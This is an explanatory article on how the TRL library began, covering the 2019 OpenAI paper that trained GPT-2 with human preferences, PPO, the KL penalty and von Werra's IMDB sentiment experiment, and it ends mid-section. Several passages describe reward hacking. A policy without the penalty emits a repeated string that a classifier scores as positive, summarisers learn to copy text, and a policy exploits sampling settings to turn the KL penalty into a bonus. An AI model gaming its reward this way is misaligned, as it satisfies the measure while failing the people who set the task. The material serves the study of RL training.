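# How TRL began: Leandro von Werra's 2020 project to train GPT-2 with PPO

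## The 2019 OpenAI experiment that TRL set out to reproduce

TRL, short for Transformers Reinforcement Learning, is an open-source Python library for training language models further after their general training. Hugging Face, which maintains much of the open software for such models, now develops it. The company's *TRL v1.0* (2026) reports more than 75 training methods and 3 million downloads a month. TRL began as the personal repository of a developer, Leandro von Werra, created on 27 March 2020 according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects.

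Von Werra started from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, a paper that OpenAI had published six months earlier. In it, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, on the judgments of paid readers. In the README of TRL's first release, *Welcome to Transformer Reinforcement Learning (trl)* on PyPI, von Werra wrote that the new code "largely follows" the structure of that paper.

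### Language models, rewards and PPO

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that might come next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. OpenAI trained it simply to predict the next word in 40GB of internet text, according to the company's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it.

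A model trained this way imitates its training text, and the usual way to steer it towards a task is to train it further on good examples of that task. Ziegler and colleagues had in mind tasks where such examples are missing or too few, and where no formula captures the goal. Researchers had often scored summaries with ROUGE, for instance, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference text, but a model can raise its ROUGE score while its summaries get worse. A model that only imitates also never learns from the mistakes it makes when it writes on its own.

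Reinforcement learning trains the model on responses it writes itself. Something outside the model gives each response a single number, the reward, and training makes the choices that led to high rewards more probable. In this role the model is called the policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next token.

Generating text is slow, so it is more efficient to run several updates on each batch of samples, but in the simplest algorithms this often changes the policy too much and ruins it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposed PPO to address this problem. For each action in the batch (for a language model, each token), PPO compares the probability under the updated policy with the probability at the time of sampling. If the action turned out better than expected, raising its probability improves the training objective only up to a limit, typically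 20 per cent above the old value. A matching limit applies to lowering the probability of an action that turned out worse than expected. Judging actions this way requires a prediction of the reward still to come, which a language model can make at every token through an extra output called a value head.

Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result of any run. PPO with the 20 per cent limit averaged 0.82. The same objective without a limit averaged −0.39, though this average is negative only because of one task.

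### From human choices to a reward

Ziegler and colleagues needed rewards for 2 million responses in each training run but had at most 60,000 human judgments, so they trained a second network to predict those judgments.

The OpenAI researchers first drew an opening text, the query x, and had the language model write four responses to it. A reader hired through the labelling company Scale AI picked the best. Offering four responses let readers compare more candidates for each query they read, and picking the best proved more reliable than rating. In an earlier version, readers rated responses from 1 to 10, and the ratings drifted during training as readers got used to the changing texts.

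The second network, the reward model, is a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for a query x and a response y. Training adjusts it so that the response the reader chose, y_b, takes as large a share as possible of this fraction:

exp r(x, y_b) / [exp r(x, y₀) + exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂) + exp r(x, y₃)]

The fraction is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a reader would choose y_b. A response that scores one point above three others with equal scores gets a probability of about 48 per cent. The researchers went through the human data only once, to avoid overfitting, and rescaled r to have mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the original model.

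PPO then trained the policy, but on a modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

π(y|x) is the probability that the policy being trained gives response y to query x, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the reference model does. The reference model is a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for departing from it. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the reference model to write some response, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the response loses 0.23 points. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the subtracted term is called the KL penalty.

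Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps some variety in the policy's output. It also keeps that output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained to judge, where its scores are meaningful. In the style tasks, the penalty also partly defined the goal, because the readers judged only style and the penalty was needed to keep the text coherent and relevant. When the researchers removed the penalty and trained against a sentiment classifier, the policy continued quite different openings with the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97 per cent positive.

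The penalty and PPO's own limit both restrain the policy, so they are easy to confuse. PPO's limit applies to changes since the previous batch, so small updates can still add up to a change of any size. The penalty is based on the policy's total change from its starting point.

Choosing β was awkward, because runs that differed only in their random seed could end at quite different distances from the reference model. In some experiments the researchers therefore fixed the distance and let β vary. After each batch they computed a relative error and corrected β by it:

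e = (KL − KL target) / KL target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

With a target of 10, a measured KL of 11 raises β by 1 per cent. A KL of 20 raises it by 2 per cent, the most that clipping allows, so one unusual batch cannot change β much. The target was 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description, where a nat is the unit of KL when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Spread over the 24 tokens of a response, 10 nats means the policy was typically about one and a half times as likely as the reference model to pick each token it wrote.

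A bug showed how well the penalty worked. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward, which would usually lead to incoherent text, but it also flipped the sign of the penalty. The model was therefore trained to produce the content that readers rated lowest while still writing natural English. Readers had instructions to give sexually explicit text low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the opening. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the bug only when the run was over.

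### Results with human readers

The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. For the style tasks, the researchers first trained it on BookCorpus, a collection of books, then gave it excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens to continue in a "positive and happy" or a "vividly descriptive" way. For the summary tasks, they gave it news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, or posts from Reddit. Each policy trained on 2 million responses, in batches of 1,024 for style and 512 for summaries, with four PPO passes over each batch. In each comparison, three readers judged each of 1,024 test texts, and the majority decided.

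| Task and human comparisons used in training | Tuned model against | Tuned model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment, 5,000 | untuned GPT-2 | 88% |
| Vivid description, 5,000 | untuned GPT-2 | 86% |
| Positive sentiment, 5,000 | GPT-2 trained on a sentiment classifier | 77% |
| Reddit summaries, 60,000 | untuned GPT-2 | 96% |
| Reddit summaries, 60,000 | human-written summaries | 96% |
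| Reddit summaries, 60,000 | first three sentences of the post | 45% |
| News summaries, 60,000 | untuned GPT-2 | 91% |
| News summaries, 60,000 | human-written summaries | 84% |
| News summaries, 60,000 | first three sentences of the article | 40% |

The 88 per cent figure for sentiment comes from the paper's detailed results and also appears in OpenAI's announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). The paper's introduction gives 86 per cent for the style tasks as a whole.

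Training for style needed few human comparisons. A sentiment model trained on 20,000 comparisons beat one trained on 5,000 by only 52 to 48 per cent. Collecting judgments on the policy's latest texts during training ("online" collection) worked no better than collecting them all beforehand from the untuned model ("offline"). These percentages need some care, because the readers who judged the final models came from the same pool as those who had trained them. Ziegler and colleagues themselves called this way of testing "perilous". Two readers shown the same four sentiment continuations picked the same one 38 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing and 62 per cent for two of the paper's authors.

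In the summarisation tasks, PPO trained GPT-2 to produce what readers rewarded, which was not quite what the researchers wanted. Readers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time, but preferred the first three sentences of the post to the model's summaries. The model had probably not learned to summarise. It mostly copied, taking 71 per cent of its sentences whole from the source for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news. Copying did keep the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 of each kind and found 26 Reddit summaries and 29 news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of each for untuned GPT-2. But they preferred the human summaries, and OpenAI attributed the readers' preference to haste, since readers can work very fast by simply picking whatever is copied.

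### The mock sentiment task

Before paying human labelers, Ziegler and colleagues tried the method on a reward they could compute. They trained a small classifier to tell positive Amazon product reviews from negative ones, using equal numbers of each. The reward for a continuation was the classifier's log odds that the text is positive, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability it gives to "positive". This is the classifier's raw score, or logit, before the last step converts it to a probability. It is 0 when p is 50 per cent, about 2.2 at 90 per cent and about 8 at 99.97 per cent, so it keeps rising even as p levels off near 100 per cent.

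The policy was the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, trained with a KL target of 8 nats. The researchers trained it in two ways. In the first, PPO received the classifier's score directly. In the second, they used the classifier to simulate a human reader who always picks the highest-scoring continuation, and trained a reward model on those picks. The experiment was meant to show that a learned reward can substitute for the actual score, and with 20,000 to 60,000 picks the second method did nearly as well as the first.

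A known reward also allows a comparison with the best possible result. For a given β, the policy that maximises the penalised reward has an exact form:

best π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

The optimal policy shifts the reference model's probabilities towards high-scoring responses, and the shift is larger when β is smaller. The researchers estimated this policy's score by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them. After 2 million training samples, PPO was still well short of the optimum, but longer training closed most of the gap.

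The classifier was a poor substitute for human judgement, as the 77 per cent in the table shows. The samples suggest why. Given a scene from a novel in which a woman rises to face a man named Gunnar, the policy trained on the classifier wrote, "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." The policy trained on human choices wrote, "Gunnar smiled at Ailia and waited for her to smile back." The first sounds like a positive customer review, which is what the classifier had learned to recognise. The task was still enough to test the training machinery, and it needed no new human labels. Von Werra's first example for TRL also trains directly against a classifier, but uses film reviews instead of Amazon reviews.

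### The code that OpenAI released

OpenAI published code with the paper. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, which von Werra co-wrote in 2022, calls it the first code released for this kind of training on language models. The code covers only the offline case, fitting a reward model to existing labels and then training a policy against that model. OpenAI also released trained models and some of the human labels, but no code for collecting new labels.

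According to the copy of the README on Ecosyste.ms, the code runs on TensorFlow 1.13.1, a version of Google's machine-learning framework. OpenAI had tested it only with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, and had tested training on machines with eight V100s, Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) of the time. The README describes only the script for sampling from a finished model as running on fewer GPUs. It labels the repository an archive, provided as is, with no updates expected.

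Shengyi Huang, Tianlin Liu and von Werra found that the code depended heavily on that hardware when they reran it for Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023). It ran out of memory on a single V100. The program splits one large batch across eight GPUs and has no gradient accumulation, a common technique that processes a batch in small portions and updates the model once at the end. Eight V100s with 16GB of memory each were not enough either. The code did run on eight V100s with 32GB each, a machine that only Amazon rented out, at about $31 an hour.

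Someone who worked in PyTorch and had one GPU could therefore read OpenAI's code but hardly use it. They would have to rewrite the PPO loop, with batches small enough to fit in one GPU's memory. Even a faithful translation could behave differently. The 2023 reproduction found that PyTorch and TensorFlow place a small constant differently in Adam, the routine that turns gradients into changes to the model. With the same settings, PyTorch's version had moved the policy about six times as far as TensorFlow's, measured by KL, after two epochs of training. The final results were roughly the same on the smallest GPT-2, but the problem was worse with the larger model.

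The remaining problem was the reward. OpenAI's labels covered only its own tasks, and the researchers had collected them on text from the 774-million-parameter model, which the public code could not run. A new task would require new people to compare samples, unless a classifier could score the text, as in the mock sentiment task. With a classifier, there was no need to collect comparisons or fit a reward model.

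## The first version of the code, spring 2020

Von Werra's repository was originally named lvwerra/trl. On 30 March 2020, three days after creating it, he published version 0.0.1 on PyPI, the public index from which Python users install packages. According to the release list in piwheels' *trl*, version 0.0.2 followed on 17 July 2020 and version 0.0.3 on 28 February 2021. PyPI lists the installable files of these two versions at only 15.2 kB each, and their READMEs are nearly the same.

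Little is public about von Werra's circumstances at the time. O'Reilly's *Leandro von Werra*, an author biography written after he joined Hugging Face, mentions several years of industry work on language-processing projects but names no earlier employer. He did not explain in the README why he started TRL. His GitHub profile includes an implementation of a paper on mathematical reasoning in neural networks and notebooks that reproduce reinforcement-learning algorithms. He evidently liked rebuilding published work, though that does not explain why he chose this paper for TRL.

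Von Werra started the repository from an nbdev template, according to Ecosyste.ms. nbdev is a tool from the deep-learning group fast.ai for writing Python libraries in Jupyter notebooks, documents that mix text, runnable code and the code's output. The developer marks the cells that belong to the library, and nbdev copies them into ordinary Python files and turns the notebooks into documentation pages.

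TRL consisted of seven notebooks. One generated the README and the overview page. Three held the library: helper functions, GPT-2 with a value head, and the PPO trainer. The remaining three held experiments with film reviews, the first of which trained a sentiment classifier. The code, its explanation and the evidence that it worked were all in notebooks, which a reader could run cell by cell.

### The parts of the library

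Von Werra built TRL on transformers, Hugging Face's library of ready-made language models, which could already download and run GPT-2 in PyTorch. TRL added the code that PPO needs, and in 2020 it supported only GPT-2.

The class `GPT2HeadWithValueModel` is GPT-2 with a value head. At each token, the smallest GPT-2 condenses the text so far into 768 numbers, and a final layer turns these into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The value head is another layer that turns the same 768 numbers into a prediction of the reward still to come. *Training a Positive Review Generator with RLHF and PPO*, an undated tutorial by Architect that uses TRL's class names, prints the code for this class, in which the value head is a single linear layer. That layer adds 769 parameters to the smallest GPT-2's 124 million. The two layers share the rest of the network, so training the value head also changes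 the weights the model uses to generate text.

`respond_to_batch` writes the responses. Von Werra used it to replace `generate`, the transformers library's own function for this, after PPO training went wrong. `generate` sometimes overrides the model's probabilities, for example by forbidding the token that ends a text until the text reaches a minimum length. PPO assumes that the policy chose each token with the probability it assigns to that token. If the policy puts almost all its probability on the forbidden token, the tokens that do appear have far lower probabilities under the policy than under the reference model. The logarithm of the policy-to-reference ratio is then strongly negative, which turns the KL penalty into a bonus. With β at 0.2, a log-probability difference of −20 would add 4 points to the reward, however bad the text.

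Plots of the log probabilities helped track down the problem, according to *Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, Weights & Biases' illustrated report on the first film-review experiment. (Weights & Biases makes software for recording training runs.) `respond_to_batch` avoids the problem by sampling directly from the model's own probabilities. Von Werra explained the reason at the end of the notebook that contains the function. In October 2020 he told a user that a clearly negative KL means something is wrong with how the program generates text.

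`PPOTrainer` does the training and, according to the README on PyPI, "just needs (query, response, reward) triplets". It does not generate text or calculate scores. It runs the model again over the finished text to get the token probabilities instead of reusing those from generation. A user asked about this apparent waste, and von Werra replied in January 2021 that he wanted to keep generation and training as separate as possible. The extra run takes little time compared with the backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change. Timings in Weights & Biases' *An Example of Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, a revised version of the same report, support this. The optimisation step took most of the total time, and the backward pass was the main bottleneck.

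### The README's minimal example

The README includes an example that trains GPT-2 on one response. It loads the smallest GPT-2 twice, once as the policy and once as the reference model, and passes both to a `PPOTrainer` with a batch size of 1. A tokenizer converts the query, "This morning I went to the", into token numbers. `respond_to_batch` continues it, and the tokenizer converts the continuation back into text so that a person or another model could judge it. The example then sets the reward to 1.0 and makes one call:

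`ppo_trainer.step(query_tensor, response_tensor, reward)`

The reward is 1.0 whatever GPT-2 writes, so the model learns nothing useful from the example. A comment in the code marks the line as the place for human feedback or another model's output. Von Werra later described the example as a proof of concept and said he had never used its settings for real training.

Real training repeats the same sequence many times, and the README divides it into three stages. In the rollout, the language model writes responses to a batch of queries. In the evaluation, each pair of query and response gets a single numerical score, which the README says can come from "a function, model, human feedback or some combination of them". The optimisation, which the README calls the most complex part, uses these scores to update the policy and takes place entirely inside `step`.

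### Inside one optimisation step

The trainer first runs the policy and the reference model over each response and records the log probability that each assigns to every token. The difference between the two, multiplied by β, is the KL penalty for that token. The score for the whole response goes to the last token only:

rewardₜ = −β × [ log π(yₜ) − log ρ(yₜ) ], plus the score if yₜ is the last token

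Here π(yₜ) and ρ(yₜ) are the two models' probabilities for the single token yₜ. The token rewards sum over the response to the penalised reward R(x, y) in the 2019 paper. The penalty is split so that each token is penalised for its own departure from the reference model. The score cannot be split this way because, as von Werra explained to a user, it is valid only for the complete text, much as some Atari games give a reward only at the end of a level.

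An invented response of three tokens shows the arithmetic. Its score is 2.0 and β is 0.2.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability, policy minus reference | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| KL penalty | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.06 |
| Score | – | – | 2.0 |
| Token reward | −0.10 | 0.02 | 1.94 |
| Value head's prediction | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Advantage | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| New target for the value head | 1.80 | 1.94 | 1.94 |

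The second token earns a small bonus because the policy was less likely to write it than the reference model was. Such bonuses are normal for single tokens, but over many responses sampled from the policy, the differences average to a positive number.

The advantage of a token measures how much better things turned out than the value head had predicted. The trainer calculates it from the last token backwards, in two parts:

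δₜ = rewardₜ + γ × Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

Aₜ = δₜ + γ × λ × Aₜ₊₁

Vₜ is the value head's prediction at token t, and V and A are 0 after the last token. The surprise δₜ is the token's reward plus the next prediction, minus the current prediction. For the third token it is 1.94 − 1.5 = 0.44, for the second 0.02 + 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.32, and for the first −0.10 + 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.10. Architect gives this calculation as a loop over the tokens in reverse order, with the same two formulas.

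TRL sets γ to 1, so a reward counts in full however many tokens later it arrives, which suits a score given only at the end. λ, which defaults to 0.95, controls how much of a later surprise is credited to an earlier token. The second token's advantage is 0.32 + 0.95 × 0.44 = 0.74, and the first token's is 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.74 = 0.80. If λ were 0, the first token would get only its own 0.10, and the calculation would depend entirely on the value head's predictions. It would get 0.86 with λ at 1, which is the total reward of 1.86 minus the prediction of 1.0. The value head's later errors don't affect that figure, but it varies more because it includes all the randomness in the rest of the response. At 0.95, a surprise at the last of 24 tokens still reaches the first at about 31 per cent of its strength.

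Before using the advantages, the trainer rescales them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a step that the invented example leaves out. This makes the size of the updates largely independent of the scale of the scores. The scale still matters because the score and the KL penalty go into the same sum, so doubling all the scores in effect halves the penalty.

The trainer then computes the policy loss. It runs the current policy over the response again and divides each token's new probability by the probability recorded at the start of the step. This ratio starts at 1 and changes as the updates accumulate. If the first token's ratio has reached 1.3 and its advantage is 0.80, the plain objective is 1.3 × 0.80 = 1.04. With the ratio capped at 1.2, the objective is 0.96. PPO uses the lower value, 0.96, which stays the same if the ratio rises further, so this token's objective no longer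 pushes its probability up. If the advantage were −0.80 instead, the plain objective would be −1.04 and the capped one −0.96. PPO would then use the plain objective, which still depends on the ratio, so training can lower the probability of a token that has become more likely by mistake.

The value head learns from the same data. Its target for each token is the old prediction plus the advantage, which gives 1.80, 1.94 and 1.94 in the example. The value loss is the squared difference between the head's current prediction and this target, as in the tutorial's code on BestHub. For the first token, the loss starts at 0.80², or 0.64. The trainer adds the weighted value loss to the policy loss and updates the whole network to reduce the sum.

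TRL made four passes over each batch, as in the 2019 paper. Von Werra stopped at four to avoid overfitting the batch and training on responses that the updated policy would no longer produce. Within each pass, he updated the model after every response, because he could not train GPT-2 on larger groups with his one GPU. This got around the memory problem that had made OpenAI's code so hard to run. Unlike gradient accumulation, this method changed the model partway through a batch. With a batch of 100 responses, TRL updated the policy 400 times before generating new responses.

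At the end of each step, the trainer adjusted β to move the KL towards a target, 6 nats by default. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that PPO's inventors suggested a cruder rule in 2017, which doubled or halved β. The 2019 paper replaced it with gradual corrections, and TRL implemented its own version of these in a class called `AdaptiveKLController`. Users could change the target or switch the adjustment off.

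### What TRL kept and what it left out

| | OpenAI's 2019 code | TRL in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | TensorFlow 1.13.1 | PyTorch, with Hugging Face's transformers |
| Language model | GPT-2 | GPT-2 |
| Policy training | PPO with a value head and an adaptive KL penalty | The same method |
| Reward | A reward model that the code fits to human choices | Any number the user supplies |
| Human labels | Some of those from the paper | None |
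| Hardware | Eight data-centre GPUs | One GPU |

TRL kept the part of OpenAI's code that trains a policy, but not the part that fits a reward model to human comparisons. Users could pass human judgments to `step` directly as numbers, but PPO needs scores for far more responses than people can judge, so in practice the early library suited tasks where a program could do the scoring.

Because the code left out the reward model, users also had to choose a sensible scale for their scores. OpenAI's researchers had fixed the scale by normalising the reward model's output. One user, Architect, trained a model on Chinese product reviews with a classifier's probability, between 0 and 1, as the reward, and the average reward rose from about 0.68 to 0.85. Another user, who was training a model to write articles on a given topic, also used scores between 0 and 1 and reported in January 2022 that the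 text deteriorated into repetitive fragments. Von Werra replied that he did not see the point of a reward that is never negative. The product-review result suggests that such a reward can work. In principle it should, because the advantage depends on how a score compares with the value head's prediction, not on whether it is above zero. The second user had also skipped the usual preliminary training on similar texts, which von Werra considered helpful for stability, so the reward may not have caused the deterioration.

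TRL can fairly be called a reimplementation of OpenAI's PPO method, but not of the paper as a whole. Von Werra rewrote the method in another framework, credited the paper and the code in the README, and by his own account mostly kept to the paper's settings. He did not include the paper's human data or summarisation tasks, or set out to match its results. His summary on PyPI describes TRL more exactly, as a PyTorch implementation of PPO for transformer language models.

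Three years later, Huang, Liu and von Werra wrote separate code for a stricter reproduction, which included the reward model. They checked this code by comparing its learning curves with those of OpenAI's original on the style tasks, and Hugging Face reports a very close match. They offered the code for teaching and recommended TRL for training larger models.

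## Teaching GPT-2 to write positive film reviews

Von Werra tested his PPO code on film reviews. GPT-2 continued a real review from its first few words and received a higher reward when the result was more positive. The notebook for this experiment was public within days of the first release, and by 2 April 2020 a user was adapting it to genetic sequences.

Hugging Face's *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews* reproduces the notebook from version 0.1.1, released after the 2020 and early 2021 versions. Von Werra also published the trained model with a short description, *GPT2-IMDB-pos*, which links to the early repository's documentation. The notebook and the description differ in some details.

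### From a review to a reward

The IMDB dataset contains 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative. Von Werra first trained the smallest GPT-2 on it for one pass through the data, using Hugging Face's ordinary script for next-token prediction. The resulting model, gpt2-imdb, was both the starting policy and the reference model. He told a user in August 2021 that he expected this preliminary training to bring the quickest gains. This training also makes the KL penalty better defined, because the reference model then generates the same kind of text as the policy.

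In version 0.1.1, each training step begins with 256 reviews, cut to their first 2 to 7 tokens. (The settings specify 2 to 8, but the code excludes the upper limit.) The policy adds 4 to 15 tokens to each one. A classifier scores the query and response together, and `PPOTrainer` updates the policy.

The 2020 code had a single setting for the query length. All six queries printed in the descriptions of von Werra's two film-review models are five tokens long, counting endings such as 's separately, so the length was probably fixed at five. Von Werra said he used queries mainly to force some variety in what the model wrote.

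The classifier is based on BERT, a Google language model that reads a whole text at once and is often used for classification. Von Werra trained it in 2020 in one of the repository's notebooks. Version 0.1.1 loads DistilBERT, a smaller model based on BERT, which he had also trained on IMDB. It produces two logits for each text, one for each class, and the reward is the logit for the positive class.

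| Text | Negative logit | Positive logit (the reward) | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "this movie was really good!!" | −2.29 | 2.56 | 99.2% |
| "this movie was really bad!!" | 2.34 | −2.73 | 0.6% |

The difference between the two logits determines the probabilities. This difference is the log odds, which OpenAI had used as the reward in its mock sentiment task. It is 4.85 for the first sentence, so TRL's reward is on a scale roughly half as large.

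The user with the genetic sequences found out why a logit is a better reward than a binary label. He had converted his classifier's output to 1 or 0, and every response scored 0, so PPO had no differences in reward to learn from. Von Werra suggested going back to the logits, which rise as a text gets closer to the desired class, even while its label would still be 0.

### Settings and training time

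Von Werra took most of the settings from Ziegler and colleagues, but his experiment was far smaller.

| | OpenAI's style tasks, 2019 | TRL notebook, version 0.1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | GPT-2, 124 million parameters |
| Preliminary training | BookCorpus | IMDB reviews |
| Query | 32 to 64 tokens | 2 to 7 tokens |
| Response | 24 tokens | 4 to 15 tokens |
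| Learning rate | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ |
| PPO passes over each batch | 4 | 4 |
| Responses per batch | 1,024 | 256 |
| Responses in the whole run | 2 million | About 20,000 |

The notebook is set to generate 20,000 responses, which the code rounds up to 79 full batches, or 20,224. The published model was trained for 100 steps of 256 responses, or 25,600 in total, about 1.3 per cent of OpenAI's number. *trl-example.py*, a user's copy of the notebook that still has the 2020 class names, uses the same settings as version 0.1.1, so the settings are older than that version. Von Werra told a user in April 2020 that he had reduced the batch size because of memory.

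Training takes about two hours on a V100, according to the notebook. The Weights & Biases report also lists two hours for the run, but on a P6000, an Nvidia workstation GPU.

The 2020 trainer used fewer responses than OpenAI but updated the model more often. OpenAI updated the policy once per pass, or about 7,800 times in a run. The 2020 trainer updated it after every response in every pass, or 102,400 times in 100 steps. Each of these updates used only one response and was much noisier. But at the same learning rate, the number of updates may help explain why the policy changed so much on so little data.

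### The results

At the end of the notebook, the original and the tuned model each continue 16 queries, with the same response length for both, and the classifier scores the results.

| Reward on 16 queries | Before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.16 | 1.69 |
| Median | −0.55 | 2.48 |

After training, at least half the texts scored about as well as "this movie was really good!!" or better. The mean was lower than the median, so some must still have scored badly.

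With only sixteen texts, a single switch from the score of the "bad" sentence to that of the "good" one would raise the mean by 0.33, so four or five such switches would account for the whole gain. The training records are stronger evidence that the scores rose, because they cover 256 new responses at every step. In the run that Weights & Biases describes, the model wrote "a broad range of mediocre reviews" during the first ten steps, and a solid band of high rewards appeared later. In February 2021 a contributor reran both of the repository's PPO notebooks on a modified version of the code and reported that they worked as expected.

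None of this measures the quality of the writing. The classifier that scored the final texts was the one PPO had trained the policy to please, and the notebook has no human ratings. The queries also came from the reviews used in training, though with openings this short, memorisation is a minor concern. *GPT2-IMDB-pos* gives three examples, with the responses cut short. Two of them are:

| Query | Before PPO | Reward | After PPO | Reward |
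|---|---|---|---|---|
| I love John's work | but I actually have to write language as in w... | −1.90 | and I hereby recommend this film. I am really... | 4.16 |
| I'd never seen a | heavier, woodier example of Victorian archite... | 3.30 | film of this caliber, and I think it's wonder... | 4.16 |

In both cases the tuned model turns to open praise of a film, which was the aim of the experiment. The architecture sentence scored 3.30 even though it contains little about any film, unless the missing words include some praise. This suggests a weakness in the reward. These scores probably come from the older BERT classifier, so they are not directly comparable with the notebook's.

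### Why the KL missed its target

According to a note in the notebook, the KL will probably not have reached its target of 6 by the end of training. The note includes a recommendation to train longer or use a higher initial β, the coefficient of the KL penalty. Since a higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, the KL must have been above 6.

The size of the rewards makes this plausible. At the initial β of 0.2, a KL of 6 lowers a response's reward by 1.2 points on average, while moving from the "bad" sentence's score to the "good" one's adds 5.3. The policy could therefore move well past the target and still increase its total reward.

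TRL was supposed to correct this by raising β, but the run was too short. Hugging Face's account of OpenAI's code gives the rule in this form:

new β = β × (1 + e × n / horizon)

Here e is the relative error in the KL, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2, and the horizon is 10,000. The number n is evidently the batch size, because OpenAI's 1,024 divided by 10,000 gives the coefficient of 0.1 in the 2019 paper. Hugging Face's *Trainer* lists the same horizon among TRL's defaults. If TRL also uses the batch size for n, each step can change β by at most 0.2 × 256 / 10,000, or about 0.5 per cent. The limits after 79 steps are then:

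highest β = 0.2 × 1.00512⁷⁹ ≈ 0.30

lowest β = 0.2 × 0.99488⁷⁹ ≈ 0.13

Even with the KL far above target throughout, β could rise by only 50%. Doubling it would take 136 steps, more than in either the notebook's run or the published model's. OpenAI used the same rule in runs of 2 million responses, about a hundred times as much data. In von Werra's experiment, the initial value of the adaptive penalty mattered much more than the adjustments to it.

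### How PPO exploited the text generator

The KL went negative twice during development. In October 2020, von Werra told a user that the transformers library's `generate` function had caused the problem both times, which led him to write a replacement, `respond_to_batch`. *trl metrics*, a dataset of comments from the project's GitHub discussions, covers this period.

A true KL divergence is never negative. TRL estimates it by averaging log π − log ρ, the difference between the policy's and the reference model's log probabilities, over the tokens in the responses. This works if the tokens come from the policy's own distribution π. If the generator alters the probabilities, the tokens come from some other distribution q, and the average is:

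average of (log π − log ρ) = KL(q, ρ) − KL(q, π)

The result is negative, and the penalty becomes a bonus, whenever q is closer to the reference model than to the policy.

Top-k sampling, which allows only the k most probable tokens, can cause this. Take an invented vocabulary of four tokens, with k set to 2:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model's probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
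| Policy's probability | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| log π − log ρ | −0.58 | −0.14 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Frequency with top-k sampling | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |

The policy has spread its probability almost evenly. With plain sampling, C and D would appear almost half the time, and the average would be 0.18, a normal penalty. Top-k sampling never picks them, so only the negative differences count and the average is −0.37. With β at 0.2, the policy gains 0.07 points per token. The text still consists only of A and B, so the policy can earn this bonus without making the text more positive.

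A minimum length has a similar effect when the policy puts nearly all its probability on the forbidden end-of-text token. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* mistakenly reverses this case, giving the end token a low probability and the other tokens high ones. A different version of the FAQ, quoted in the forum thread *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, describes it correctly and adds a third case. When a program generates several responses together, it adds padding tokens to the shorter ones, and the policy can earn a bonus by making the padding improbable. Von Werra had named padding and the minimum length as the features the policy exploited in his own runs.

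The FAQ notes that exploiting such a fault can be much easier than learning the intended task. To improve sentiment, the model has to find suitable words for each opening, but it can get the bonus through a general shift in probabilities. The total reward can then rise while the text gets worse, so users have to watch the sentiment score and the KL separately.

The remedy is to make the generator sample from exactly the distribution that the trainer evaluates. `respond_to_batch` did so in 2020. By version 0.1.1 the notebook had returned to `generate`, with its special features switched off:

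- `do_sample=True` draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable one.
- `top_k=0.0` removes the limit on the number of candidate tokens.
- `top_p=1.0` switches off nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens up to a chosen total probability.
- `min_length=-1` allows the end token at any point.

OpenAI's code also sampled from the whole vocabulary and avoided the end-token problem by always generating a fixed number of tokens. Its researchers made the text less random by using a temperature of 0.7, which makes probable tokens more probable. They built this scaling into the model, so the log probabilities used in training included it. When Huang, Liu and von Werra left out the scaling in an informal test for their 2023 reproduction, the KL rose faster than expected and performance deteriorated.

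Plain sampling removes this cause of negative KL, but training can fail in other ways. The 2023 reproduction suggests that PyTorch's more aggressive early updates may also contribute. Later versions of TRL warn users when the KL turns negative and advise them to check the generation settings. In the forum thread *Unstable PPO training*, a user reported getting this warning with a KL of −5,529.82 and had found no fix after changing several settings.

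### Choosing the sentiment with a control word

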